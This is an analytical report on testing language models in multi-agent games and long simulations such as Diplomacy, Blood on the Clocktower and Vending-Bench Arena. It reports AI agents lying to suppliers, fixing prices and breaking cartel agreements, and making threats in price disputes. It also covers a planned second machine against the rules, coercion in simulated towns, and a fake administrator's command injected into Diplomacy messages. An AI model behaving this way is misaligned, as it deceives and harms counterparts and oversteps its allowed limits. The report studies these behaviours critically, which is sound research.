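GPT-5.5 ranks first, with about a 99.8% chance of being better than second-placed GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 has only about a 66% chance of being better than GPT-5.3-Codex, which ranks third. GPT-5.2 Pro ranks seventh after just five games, but its interval runs from 0.37 to 4.67, so it could belong almost anywhere in the table.

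How much models favor finalists from their own developer differs between developers. An OpenAI finalist was 15.7 percentage points more likely to get a vote from another OpenAI model than from a model made elsewhere. The estimates for Google (10.4 points), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) could be due to chance. The players' names were hidden, so models may have preferred arguments written in a style like their own, though Murphy did not test this. OpenAI made 11 of the 49 models, so its finalists had more chances to face jurors from their own developer. Same-developer voting can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both come from OpenAI, but it may have widened OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

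Players do well by persuading the voters, who are other language models. In a sample game that Murphy published, one player accused two rivals of coordinating because they were using nearly identical phrases. One of the two had just said publicly that they had agreed on a shared voting criterion. The accused pair and a third player voted the accuser out for dwelling on alliances, and one of the pair later won. Human voters might have given the accuser more credit.

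### Whether a competition can saturate

Agent Island has no maximum score, so Murphy considers it unlikely to saturate. But he acknowledges that if new models stop improving at the game, the top models will trade wins and the ranking will no longer separate them. This would be another kind of saturation, and it could happen while models were still improving at other tasks.

A more basic problem is that the skill numbers are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. Doubling all of them would leave every predicted result unchanged, and only a starting assumption that the average is about 1 sets the scale. If GPT-5.5 stayed unchanged while its rivals caught up, its share of wins would fall from nearly half to a seventh. In a new pool of equally good models, its estimated skill would be about 1. A leaderboard can therefore produce clear winners every year without showing how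 much the models have improved.

Keeping old models in the pool would help, because a new model's results against them would show progress. Murphy stopped entering some models because they performed badly, cost too much or had unreliable providers. Those models' earlier games still count, but newer models can no longer play against them. A frozen set of opponents, like the one from MindGames, gives scores a fixed meaning, but a strong enough model will eventually win nearly every game, and the test will then no longer separate the strongest models. An organiser who wants a stable scale that can still measure stronger models has to keep adding new opponents while some of the old ones still play.

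The benchmark's resistance to contamination is also limited, because its game logs are public and a later model trained on them could learn which pitches win votes.

### Diplomacy with and without negotiation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers fight over Europe in 1901. Players exchange messages, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so they can break their promises. A player often needs an ally's support to take territory, but only one power can win.

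In *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 project by the technology publication Every, 18 language models played Diplomacy in groups of seven. According to Every's account, the models that did best learned to lie and betray. OpenAI's o3 manipulated the other models, while Claude often chose peace over winning. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* adds that the Claude models kept cooperating even when they needed to deceive others to survive.

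These rules allow lying and reward conquest, which puts a model that prefers peace at a disadvantage. The results don't show that the peaceful models played with less skill, or that deception would succeed against more suspicious opponents. The country a model played also affected its behaviour. Every notes that DeepSeek R1's personality changed with its country, so differences between models that played different countries are partly due to the countries.

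A later version of the project, described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), controlled for much of this by having every tested model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. Models scored points for surviving, holding territory and winning early. The two best models were o3 and Kimi K2.

The researchers then repeated the test for o3 and Kimi K2 without any messages. With negotiation, o3 had beaten Kimi K2 by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, but without it the lead grew to 3.1 points. If o3 owed its success mainly to deceiving others, removing the messages should have hurt it. Duffy and colleagues suggest instead that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. The result weakens the idea from the 2025 matches that the best liar wins, but it is only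 suggestive, because the researchers did not test whether the two gaps differ significantly, and six copies of one small model may be unusual negotiating partners.

They also counted broken promises for four models, not including o3. Kimi K2 broke about 51% of its promises over eight games and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 35%. A language model did the counting and treated inaction as betrayal, so the figures include promises that a player forgot or carried out badly. Kimi K2 was aggressive towards weak opponents but more restrained against stronger ones, which suggests that its behaviour in the benchmark depended partly on facing Devstral-Small.

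The opponents' weaknesses can matter more than the quality of an argument. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues had one model try to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lying improved relations 11% of the time, and inserting a fake administrator's command into an ordinary message did so 31% of the time. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had little success. A contest against such opponents would therefore reward prompt injection more than diplomacy.

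### Playing both honest and deceptive roles

Blood on the Clocktower is a social deduction game whose rules assign some players the role of deceiving the others. The evil players know who their teammates are, but the good players don't know who is on which side. Each day, everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the lead evil player, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

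*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which the good team was all copies of one model and the evil team was all copies of another. GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to Astra winning 92% of games between the two.

In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. Another evil player, whose power had already taken effect, told the Demon to accuse him. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed him and then learned from another role's power that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and won. This took planning and teamwork, but it also worked because the opponents treated one correct accusation as strong proof of honesty. A team that expected evil players to sacrifice each other might have been more careful.

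The evil team can hardly win without deceiving the others, so its success shows that a model can lie when its role calls for it, but not that the model tends to lie when it has a choice. Because the whole team consisted of copies of the same model, the results also don't show whether Astra would coordinate as well with other developers' models.

A single Elo rating combines a model's skill at lying with its skill at catching liars. Clocktower Radio, another leaderboard for the same game, reports the two sides separately. In a May 2026 snapshot, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had nearly the same overall rating (1747 and 1743).

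| Model | Win rate as good | Win rate as evil |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 88% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% |
| All games | 60% | 40% |

Kimi K2.6 seems better at lying and MiMo at deduction, but they had played only 34 and 26 matches, so the difference could be luck. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, each match consists of two games with the same roles and the teams swapped. The good side wins 60% of the time, so without the swap, a model that happened to play on the good side more often would rise in the ranking.

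GPT-5.5, the clear leader in Agent Island, ranked sixth in Clocktower Radio, with a rating of 1678. The margins of error are wide enough that it might belong in first place, so the Clocktower Radio results neither confirm nor contradict Agent Island's order at the top.

### How much of a ranking comes from the harness

Some of the largest effects in these contests come from changes that don't alter the model. Duffy and colleagues found that small models wasted many turns in Diplomacy by ordering their armies to stay put. When they rewrote the prompt to demand attacks, Devstral-Small went from winning three games out of ten to nine. Claude's restraint in the 2025 matches may have been a lasting disposition, but nobody reports having tried an equally forceful prompt on it.

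One MindGames team tested three harnesses for Secret Mafia, all with GPT-5 mini. The model won 15% of games with a minimal prompt, 32% with strategic advice, and 70% when one copy assessed the situation and another chose the action. But when another team, RLGaming, gave a small model a memory of what each player had said, the model's win rate fell from 25% to 17%. It rose to 45% after the team trained the model to use the memory. Each team ran its own tests and chose its own opponents, so the percentages are not comparable between teams.

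Even the amount of reasoning a model is allowed can change its rating substantially. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5 mini was rated 1232 on its low reasoning setting and 1420 on medium, a gap at which the medium setting would be expected to win about 75% of games between the two. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rating fell from 1429 on low to 1327 on medium. A leaderboard that tested each model on only one setting could rank either model higher, depending on the settings chosen.

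The harness and the rules can also change while a leaderboard is running. Clocktower Radio reports that one change to its harness significantly improved performance across the board. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists several corrections made to the game's rules in April, along with a switch from Elo to a related rating method. The ratings use all match outcomes, so they presumably combine games from before and after these corrections.

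### When entrants can study their rivals

In most of these games, an agent sees only what its opponents say and do. In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), it also sees their code. Language-model agents write programs that play Gomoku (five in a row), poker, chess or bridge over four rounds. After each round, every agent receives all its rivals' programs and the match logs, and may rewrite its own program.

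This turns a test of skill into a test of skill and learning, and the final ranking alone can't separate them. If everyone improves equally, nobody moves. An agent may also write a better program and still drop a place because a rival copied its best idea. Fu and colleagues deal with this by keeping the old programs and letting programs from different rounds play each other. Their measure of how well agent $i$ adapts to its rivals is

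$$C_i=\operatorname{average}_{n\ge 2}\left(A_i^{\,n}-B_i^{\,n-1}\right)$$

where $A_i^{\,n}$ is the average score of the agent's new program against its rivals' programs from the previous round, and $B_i^{\,n-1}$ is what its old program scored against the same programs. The opponents are identical in both terms, so the difference comes from the agent's own revision. A second measure compares each later program with the agent's first one, using every program from all four rounds as opponents. This guards against mistaking a trick that beats last round's rivals for general progress.

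Agents that started well did not always improve in later rounds. In Gomoku, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the best first program of six models, with a score of 0.88 out of 1, but its later programs scored 0.45 lower on average against the full set. OpenAI's Codex, in a separate tournament for commercial coding agents, started at 0.47 and gained 0.45. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, since an agent that starts near the top has little room to improve. Most agents showed no clear trend. Across all entrants, programs tended to improve from round to round in poker and to get worse in chess.

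Changing the rules also changed the ranking. In standard poker, Claude Sonnet 4's first program scored 0.58 and GPT-5's scored 0.16. In a variant with some cards removed and some hand rankings swapped, Claude's scored 0.13 and GPT-5's scored 0.87. Fu and colleagues use such variants to discourage agents from relying on memorised strategies. The models also differed less in the commercial agents than when they all used the same basic tools. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the harness affects how much of a model's ability the results reflect.

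A CATArena score measures how well an agent writes a program, and the program may not play as the model would. When the researchers gave the model and its program the same chess endgames, the two often chose different moves. The scores are therefore more relevant to a company that wants an agent to build a trading program than to one that wants the model to make each trade itself.

The first stage of MindGames also let teams learn between games. The share of Codenames games with an error fell from 85% in that stage to 39% in the final. Some of the improvement must have come from teams fixing their agents, but the organisers had also removed agents that didn't qualify, and we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

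### Who enters, and with what

An open contest attracts approaches that a research group might never think to include. One MindGames team entered a network with 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the small language models it competed with. The team used language models only as teachers during training, and the network won 78% of its Blotto games in the team's own tests. In2AI's model, which had 8 billion parameters and extra training on the games, finished first even in the division without a size limit. It was rated 38.0, just ahead of a system that used GPT-5 with prompts written for each game, which was rated 37.1.

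But In2AI's result doesn't show that a small trained model beats GPT-5 at these games, because the two teams' prompts and settings also differed. A contest ranks complete entries, each of which combines a model, a harness and the effort of the people who built it. Finding out which of these made the difference would take tests that each change only one.

The entrants also aren't a random sample of the agents a company's system might meet. Teams enter when they have time and expect to do well, and they tune their agents to the announced rules. RLGaming acknowledges that its trained Blotto agents learned to counter particular opponents' allocations. The selection is easier to see when organisers choose the models themselves. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, which ranks models at the deduction game Werewolf, warns that it included only models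 that already play reasonably well, so last place doesn't mean a model is bad.

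## Long simulations of markets and societies

Most games in public contests end within a few dozen turns, so a broken promise or a careless purchase has little time to hurt the player who made it. Some companies instead run simulations that last for weeks or a whole simulated year. An agent that overpays in spring has less money for stock in summer, and an agent that cheats a rival may need that rival's help later. These simulations are slow and expensive, so most published comparisons come from about half a dozen runs, and some from only one.

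### One vending machine for a year

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email and moves deliveries from a storage room into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. If the model can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early.

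Under the instructions, the model must maximise its profits, and only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Unsold stock is worth nothing, so a good manager should stop restocking shortly before the end.

Even the single-player test includes other agents. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer. Reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs designed these characters after running real vending machines, and every model has to deal with them. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The models that earn the most use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers.

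### Several machines at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each model's score is its own bank balance. The models know that the other sellers are AI agents but not which models they are, because each agent uses a human name.

Nothing enforces the agreements the models make. They can report unfair behaviour to a fictional management, but according to Inc. Russia, it accepted the complaints in the July 2026 games and never acted on them. Sellers therefore risk no fine for forming a cartel, and if one breaks a promise, only its rivals can punish it.

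The instructions can also add pressure. *Andon Labs* summarizes what the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model, says about the company Andon Labs. It quotes a prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. Misconduct under such a prompt shows what a model will do when told that its survival depends on profit, but it may behave differently under milder instructions.

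Competition also changes which skills matter. A model that runs the only vending machine can charge slightly too much and still make sales. In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a seller that makes a small pricing mistake can lose nearly all its sales of a product.

### The best solo seller can lose in the Arena

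In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record in the single-player test with an average of $11,182 over five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. When the two competed against each other and Kimi K3 in the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400. Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200, TechFeed reports.

Opus 5 came first only in the solo test, but some of the press coverage mixed up that test with the Arena, the three-way competition. Vending Times gives $11,182 as Opus 5's balance in the competition, which would make it the winner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) puts the solo record and the broken truces from the Arena in one sentence. TechFeed's report summarises an article whose headline says that Opus 5 colluded with rivals to win.

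The table compares the average balances of the five models that have published results for both tests. The first two models played in the July round, and the other three played each other in September, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
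| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All five earned less in the Arena, but the last column doesn't measure the effect of competition alone. The July machines stood on a busy tourist street, which may have had more customers than the single-player location, and the two groups of models faced different rivals.

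The July reversal could easily be luck. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists solo averages of $11,182 ± $2,094 for Opus 5 and $9,619 ± $1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranges overlap, and a $400 gap in the Arena is small compared with those ranges. In September, GPT-6 Sol came first in both tests. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 swapped places, but only $164 separated them in the Arena.

An earlier round provides better evidence that the order can change. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 alone and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, with ranges that were far apart. Yet GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That article relays a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though the post cites Andon Labs' results.

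### A price floor that its author undercut

The most detailed account of a price agreement is Inc. Russia's report on the July round. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement, and asked for a fine or disqualification.

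The offer was tempting because undercutting the other sellers, even by a cent, could be very profitable. Suppose customers always buy the cheapest bottle and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each bottle earns 65 cents, so three sellers charging that price make an average of 21.7 cents each per customer. If one seller drops to $2.14 and the others stay at $2.15, it makes 64 cents per customer, almost three times as much.

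Matching the lower price is a weak punishment. From the second day on, each seller makes 21.3 cents per customer, only a third of a cent less than before. The cheat gained 42.3 cents per customer on the first day, so with the same number of customers each day, the lower price would take 127 days to cancel that gain. If the rivals instead sold at cost for two days and then returned to $2.15, the cheat would lose 43.3 cents per customer and end up slightly worse off than if it had kept its word.

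Claude Opus 4.8 had used a threat of this kind in an earlier round. It told a rival that Claude and another seller had much larger reserves and that the rival would run out of money first in a price war, then asked the rival to raise its prices again. The threat weakens as the end of the year approaches, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It tried to divide the market by product type and set minimum prices, while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These totals don't show which model was the least trustworthy, because a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break them.

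Opus 5 also went beyond the business it was supposed to run. It became a wholesaler and offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, with a price war as the alternative. It planned to install a second machine, although the rules allowed only one. Despite these tactics, it finished second. A repeated prisoner's dilemma would not have revealed this behavior.

### Whether misconduct pays

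Lying clearly got models a lower price in some individual deals. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had also been buying elsewhere. It got a 40% discount, according to Claude World. In September, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

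Price-fixing can also raise revenue. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited its three rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. In a later round, Opus 4.8 raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to a cartel.

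But the models that behaved worst did not usually win:

| Round in 2026 | Result in the Arena | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 used clean tactics; Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June (5 games) | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed cartels; Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 refused |
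| July (6 games) | GPT-5.6 Sol, then Opus 5, then Kimi K3 | Opus 5 broke the most agreements |
| September (4 games) | GPT-6 Sol, then Opus 5.5, then Grok 4.7 | None colluded; all three deceived suppliers |

A cartel's effect on the ranking is hard to judge because higher prices also help sellers that never joined. A seller outside the agreement can charge slightly less than the members and take most of their customers. GPT-5.5 may have benefited this way in June, when Fable 5 was proposing agreements and Opus 4.8 was accepting them. A model could therefore organise a cartel that raises every seller's profits and still finish last.

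Opus 4.8 is the best evidence that honesty lowers earnings. Andon Labs found none of the lying to suppliers or power-seeking that it had seen in other recent Claude models, and Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessors. But most of the reasons Andon Labs gives for the lower earnings have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it charged far more for a Coke than its rivals and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped.

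Opus 4.8 also earned much more with its reasoning effort set to "High" than to "Max", though still less than Opus 4.7. On "Max", it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it filled its context window (the text a model can take in at once) more often and had to replace older messages with summaries more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. Honesty may explain some of the remaining gap between the two models, since Opus 4.7, whose bargaining tactics included lying, got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

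GPT-6 Astra has the highest average in the single-player test, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second and is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for. The top score therefore didn't require lying, but these results don't show how misconduct affects earnings, because the models also differ in skill. Measuring that would require two versions of one model that differ only in whether they will lie or collude.

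### Cartels need willing partners

How often a model colludes depends partly on its rivals. In the June games, Opus 4.8 joined cartels when Fable 5 invited it but never proposed one. If GPT-5.5 had been its only rival, Opus 4.8 might not have colluded at all.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports a larger comparison from the company's other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test), so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Email volume doesn't account for the whole difference, though, because Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 was also more than twice as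 likely as Opus 4.8 to use a given email for coordination.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 looks more decisive. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 joined none in its four. The rivals may explain some of this difference, because Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed the price floor, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded. But Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. A lack of willing partners can't explain those rejections, so they are better evidence of a changed disposition than the cartel counts are.

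The reasons a model gives for refusing also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity were more important than the short-term gains from collusion. When Opus 4.8 turned down a bad idea, it seemed mainly worried about being caught. In one case, it decided not to raise prices with a rival because doing so was risky and probably against the rules. In another, it noted that the reporting tool did not list price coordination as an offence, and went ahead. A model that reasons this way might behave well in a market with an active regulator and badly in one without, and the Arena only tests markets without an active regulator.

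Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

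According to Inc. Russia, the researchers were similarly cautious about the July results. They acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that Vending-Bench provides individual observations more than a firm basis for comparing models' reliability. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this makes the results irrelevant. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

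Deciding whether a false statement is a lie also takes judgment, because models often misremember prices. In its September report, Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. This standard is sensible, but it will miss lies told after the true price has dropped out of the context window.

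### Five simulated towns

Emergence World, which the New York company Emergence AI presented in May 2026, is much less restrictive than the vending machine simulations, where every agent has the same job and goal. A newsletter article also called *Emergence World* describes the set-up. Five worlds ran in parallel, each with ten agents and planned to last 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini each filled one world, and the fifth had a mixture of models. The agents had professions, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, including destructive ones such as arson. They also needed "ComputeCredits" to stay alive.

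alphai.cz (2026) reproduces the company's crime counts:

| World | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | No recorded crime |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime kept rising for all 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The society collapsed within about four days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All ten agents died within a week |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |

Angelo's (2026) Fortune report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, led with Claude as the safest model and Grok as the one that committed about 180 crimes and went extinct. The crime totals need adjusting for how long each world lasted. Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's committed 183 in about four days, which is roughly 46 crimes a day in both worlds.

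GPT-5 Mini's low count is also a misleading measure of good behaviour, because its agents starved. alphai.cz describes a week of meetings about cooperation and social contracts in which nobody did what they needed to survive. Gizmodo reports that the agents made only two formal proposals in that time and interprets this as hardly bothering to do anything. Both descriptions could be true if the agents talked a lot but decided little. The Gemini agents made 26 proposals and voted down 27% of them, so a working system of government didn't prevent crime in their world.

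GPT-5 Mini's failure resembles that of models that leave a vending machine empty. In both cases, an agent has to keep doing a dull task while more interesting ones distract it, and a ten-round game would not reveal this weakness.

### Claude in the mixed world

Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own world but used coercion in the mixed one, which is the result most relevant to the effect of opponents. According to Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026), the researchers call this "normative drift" or "cross-contamination". Both terms imply that the other agents changed Claude's standards.

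Claude may instead have kept the same strategy and faced new situations, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini may have done in the poker experiments. An agent that threatens others only after being attacked will never threaten anyone in a peaceful town. To test which explanation is right in Emergence World, the researchers could move Claude's agents back to a town of their own after a week among the others. The coercion should continue for a while if the agents' standards had drifted, but stop if it was a response to threats.

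The mixed world's total of 352 crimes isn't enough to tell whether any model changed its behaviour there. If the four models had equal shares of the population and each behaved as it did in its own world, the expected total would be a quarter of the four worlds' combined crimes, or 217. But Grok's agents might survive longer among other models. If they had kept up their daily rate for the full 15 days, the expected total would be about 343, close to the actual count, without any change in behaviour. Deaths would also have affected the total, so a daily count of crimes by each model's living agents would be much more informative.

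Each world ran only once, so chance could explain much of what happened. The ten agents in a town are not independent tests, because each agent's behaviour affects the others. In Vaid's programming experiments, a single planted cheater spread cheating through a large network. One early fire in Grok's town might have set off reprisals that would not have happened in another run. Luck is a less likely explanation for GPT-5 Mini's result, because all ten agents failed to look after themselves, although they may have copied this neglect from each other.

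Commercial interests are another reason to want independent repetitions. Emergence AI sells AI to businesses, and its argument that short tests miss long-term dangers supports demand for platforms like its own. Andon Labs tests models for developers, including Anthropic. It shows little sign of favouring Anthropic, since its reports have criticised several Claude models in detail, but dramatic misconduct also draws attention to its benchmark.

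### What the extra realism costs

Long simulations have produced behaviour that the short games did not allow, such as a wholesaler using its discounts to control rivals' prices. A single clear case is enough to show that a model is capable of something, but estimating how often it happens, or working out what caused it, is much harder. Two runs of Vending-Bench can differ in which suppliers the model finds, which of them fail, when deliveries arrive and what the rivals write, so after a few simulated weeks the two businesses may have little in common.

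Repeated runs would average out these differences, but they are expensive. A single-player year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model's final balance typically varies by $1,500 from one Arena game to the next, and two models' balances vary independently. Six games can then reliably detect only leads of about $2,400 or more, by the same reasoning as in the formula for comparing models across opponents. Confirming a $400 lead like GPT-5.6 Sol's over Opus 5 would take around 220 games, and the result would apply only to one set of three models.

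Replaying a short part of the year would take less compute. Andon Labs could save a game on the day GPT-5.6 Sol proposes its price floor, then run the next few days a hundred times with different models in Opus 5's place. Every model would face the same offer with the same stock and history. The replays would show how often each model agrees, cheats or reports the proposal, but they would end too early to show whether cheating leaves it worse off by December.

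## Evidence from systems in real use

German petrol stations provide a longer record of automated competition than any of these simulations, with real money at stake. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a federal agency, which passes the data to websites, apps and navigation systems. Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used prices from every station in the country from 2016 to 2018 to estimate how the software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

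### Working out who had the software

There is no public record of which stations bought the software or when, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from three measures of a station's behaviour: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. For each station, they found the week in which each measure shifted most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three shifts fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

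Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as having a better manager. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that pays for software makes adoption more likely at well-run and badly run stations alike. The method fails if the same head offices also did something else that raised margins, such as telling their stations to charge more. As a check, the economists used the quality of local broadband as the predictor instead, since the software needs a fast connection, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

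### One adopter or two

On average, adoption raised a station's margin by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. The effect differed greatly between local markets, which Assad and colleagues defined by postcode:

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

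This is direct evidence that the effect of a deployed system depends on who else uses one. A company that tried the software at one of two stations in a town, while its rival still set prices by hand, would probably have concluded that it doesn't raise margins. A regulator who studied the same trial would have concluded that it is harmless. (The figures for two stations are averages over the market, so they could miss a gain for one station at the other's expense.)

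The results for stations without rivals help to rule out the possibility that the software raised margins by forecasting demand better. Better forecasting should have helped these stations too, but their average margin didn't change significantly and their highest prices fell.

Where both stations had adopted, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after the other did. Their responses to price increases did not change in the same way. Fast matching makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose that two stations each earn 8 cents per litre, share the day's drivers equally and start every morning at the same price. If one cuts its price by a cent, it earns 7 cents per litre on all the petrol sold in town until the other matches it, and 7 cents per litre on half the petrol after that. With steady sales over 24 hours, the cut raises its profit only if the rival takes more than about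 3.4 hours to respond. In the simulated vending business, a seller that undercut its partners had a day before they reacted.

Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, so a trial of a few months would have missed the effect. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned not to compete, though they found no direct evidence of unlawful conduct by any company. They also cite theoretical work in which pricing algorithms raise prices without any collusion.

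The environment probably mattered as well. The reporting rule, which the authorities introduced partly because they were worried about collusion, lets every program see every rival's price at once. Such software might have much less effect in a market where sellers can't track each other's prices so closely.

### The limits of inferred adoption

The estimates depend on how the economists identify adopters. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four, describe a later version of the study in an article with the same title. The later version uses four markers, including how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather, and classes about 20% of stations as adopters instead of 30%. The average effect of adoption rises from 9% to about 15%. For markets where every station adopted, the estimate rose from 28% in the 2020 version by Assad and colleagues to 38% in 2021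 and almost 40% in 2023, when it also covered markets with three stations. In the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins in markets with two or three stations still rise only if every station in the market adopts.

A harder problem is that a station's behaviour may change because its rival's did. If one station installs software and starts changing its price many times a day, an attentive manager across the road may respond faster and more often too. The economists could then count both stations as adopters, although only one has the software. The markers for oil prices and weather should reduce this error, but removing it would require purchase records.

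The data also don't show which software each station used. Clark and Ershov note that two stations with the same supplier might coordinate through that supplier, whereas two different programs would have to learn to accommodate each other. In the terms used for language models, nobody knows how many of these markets were self-play rather than mixed play.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

When an AI agent runs a shop, its most important counterparts may be its customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a project with Andon Labs in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

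Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a later phase, in which newer models replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and added a second agent to design merchandise and a third to act as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

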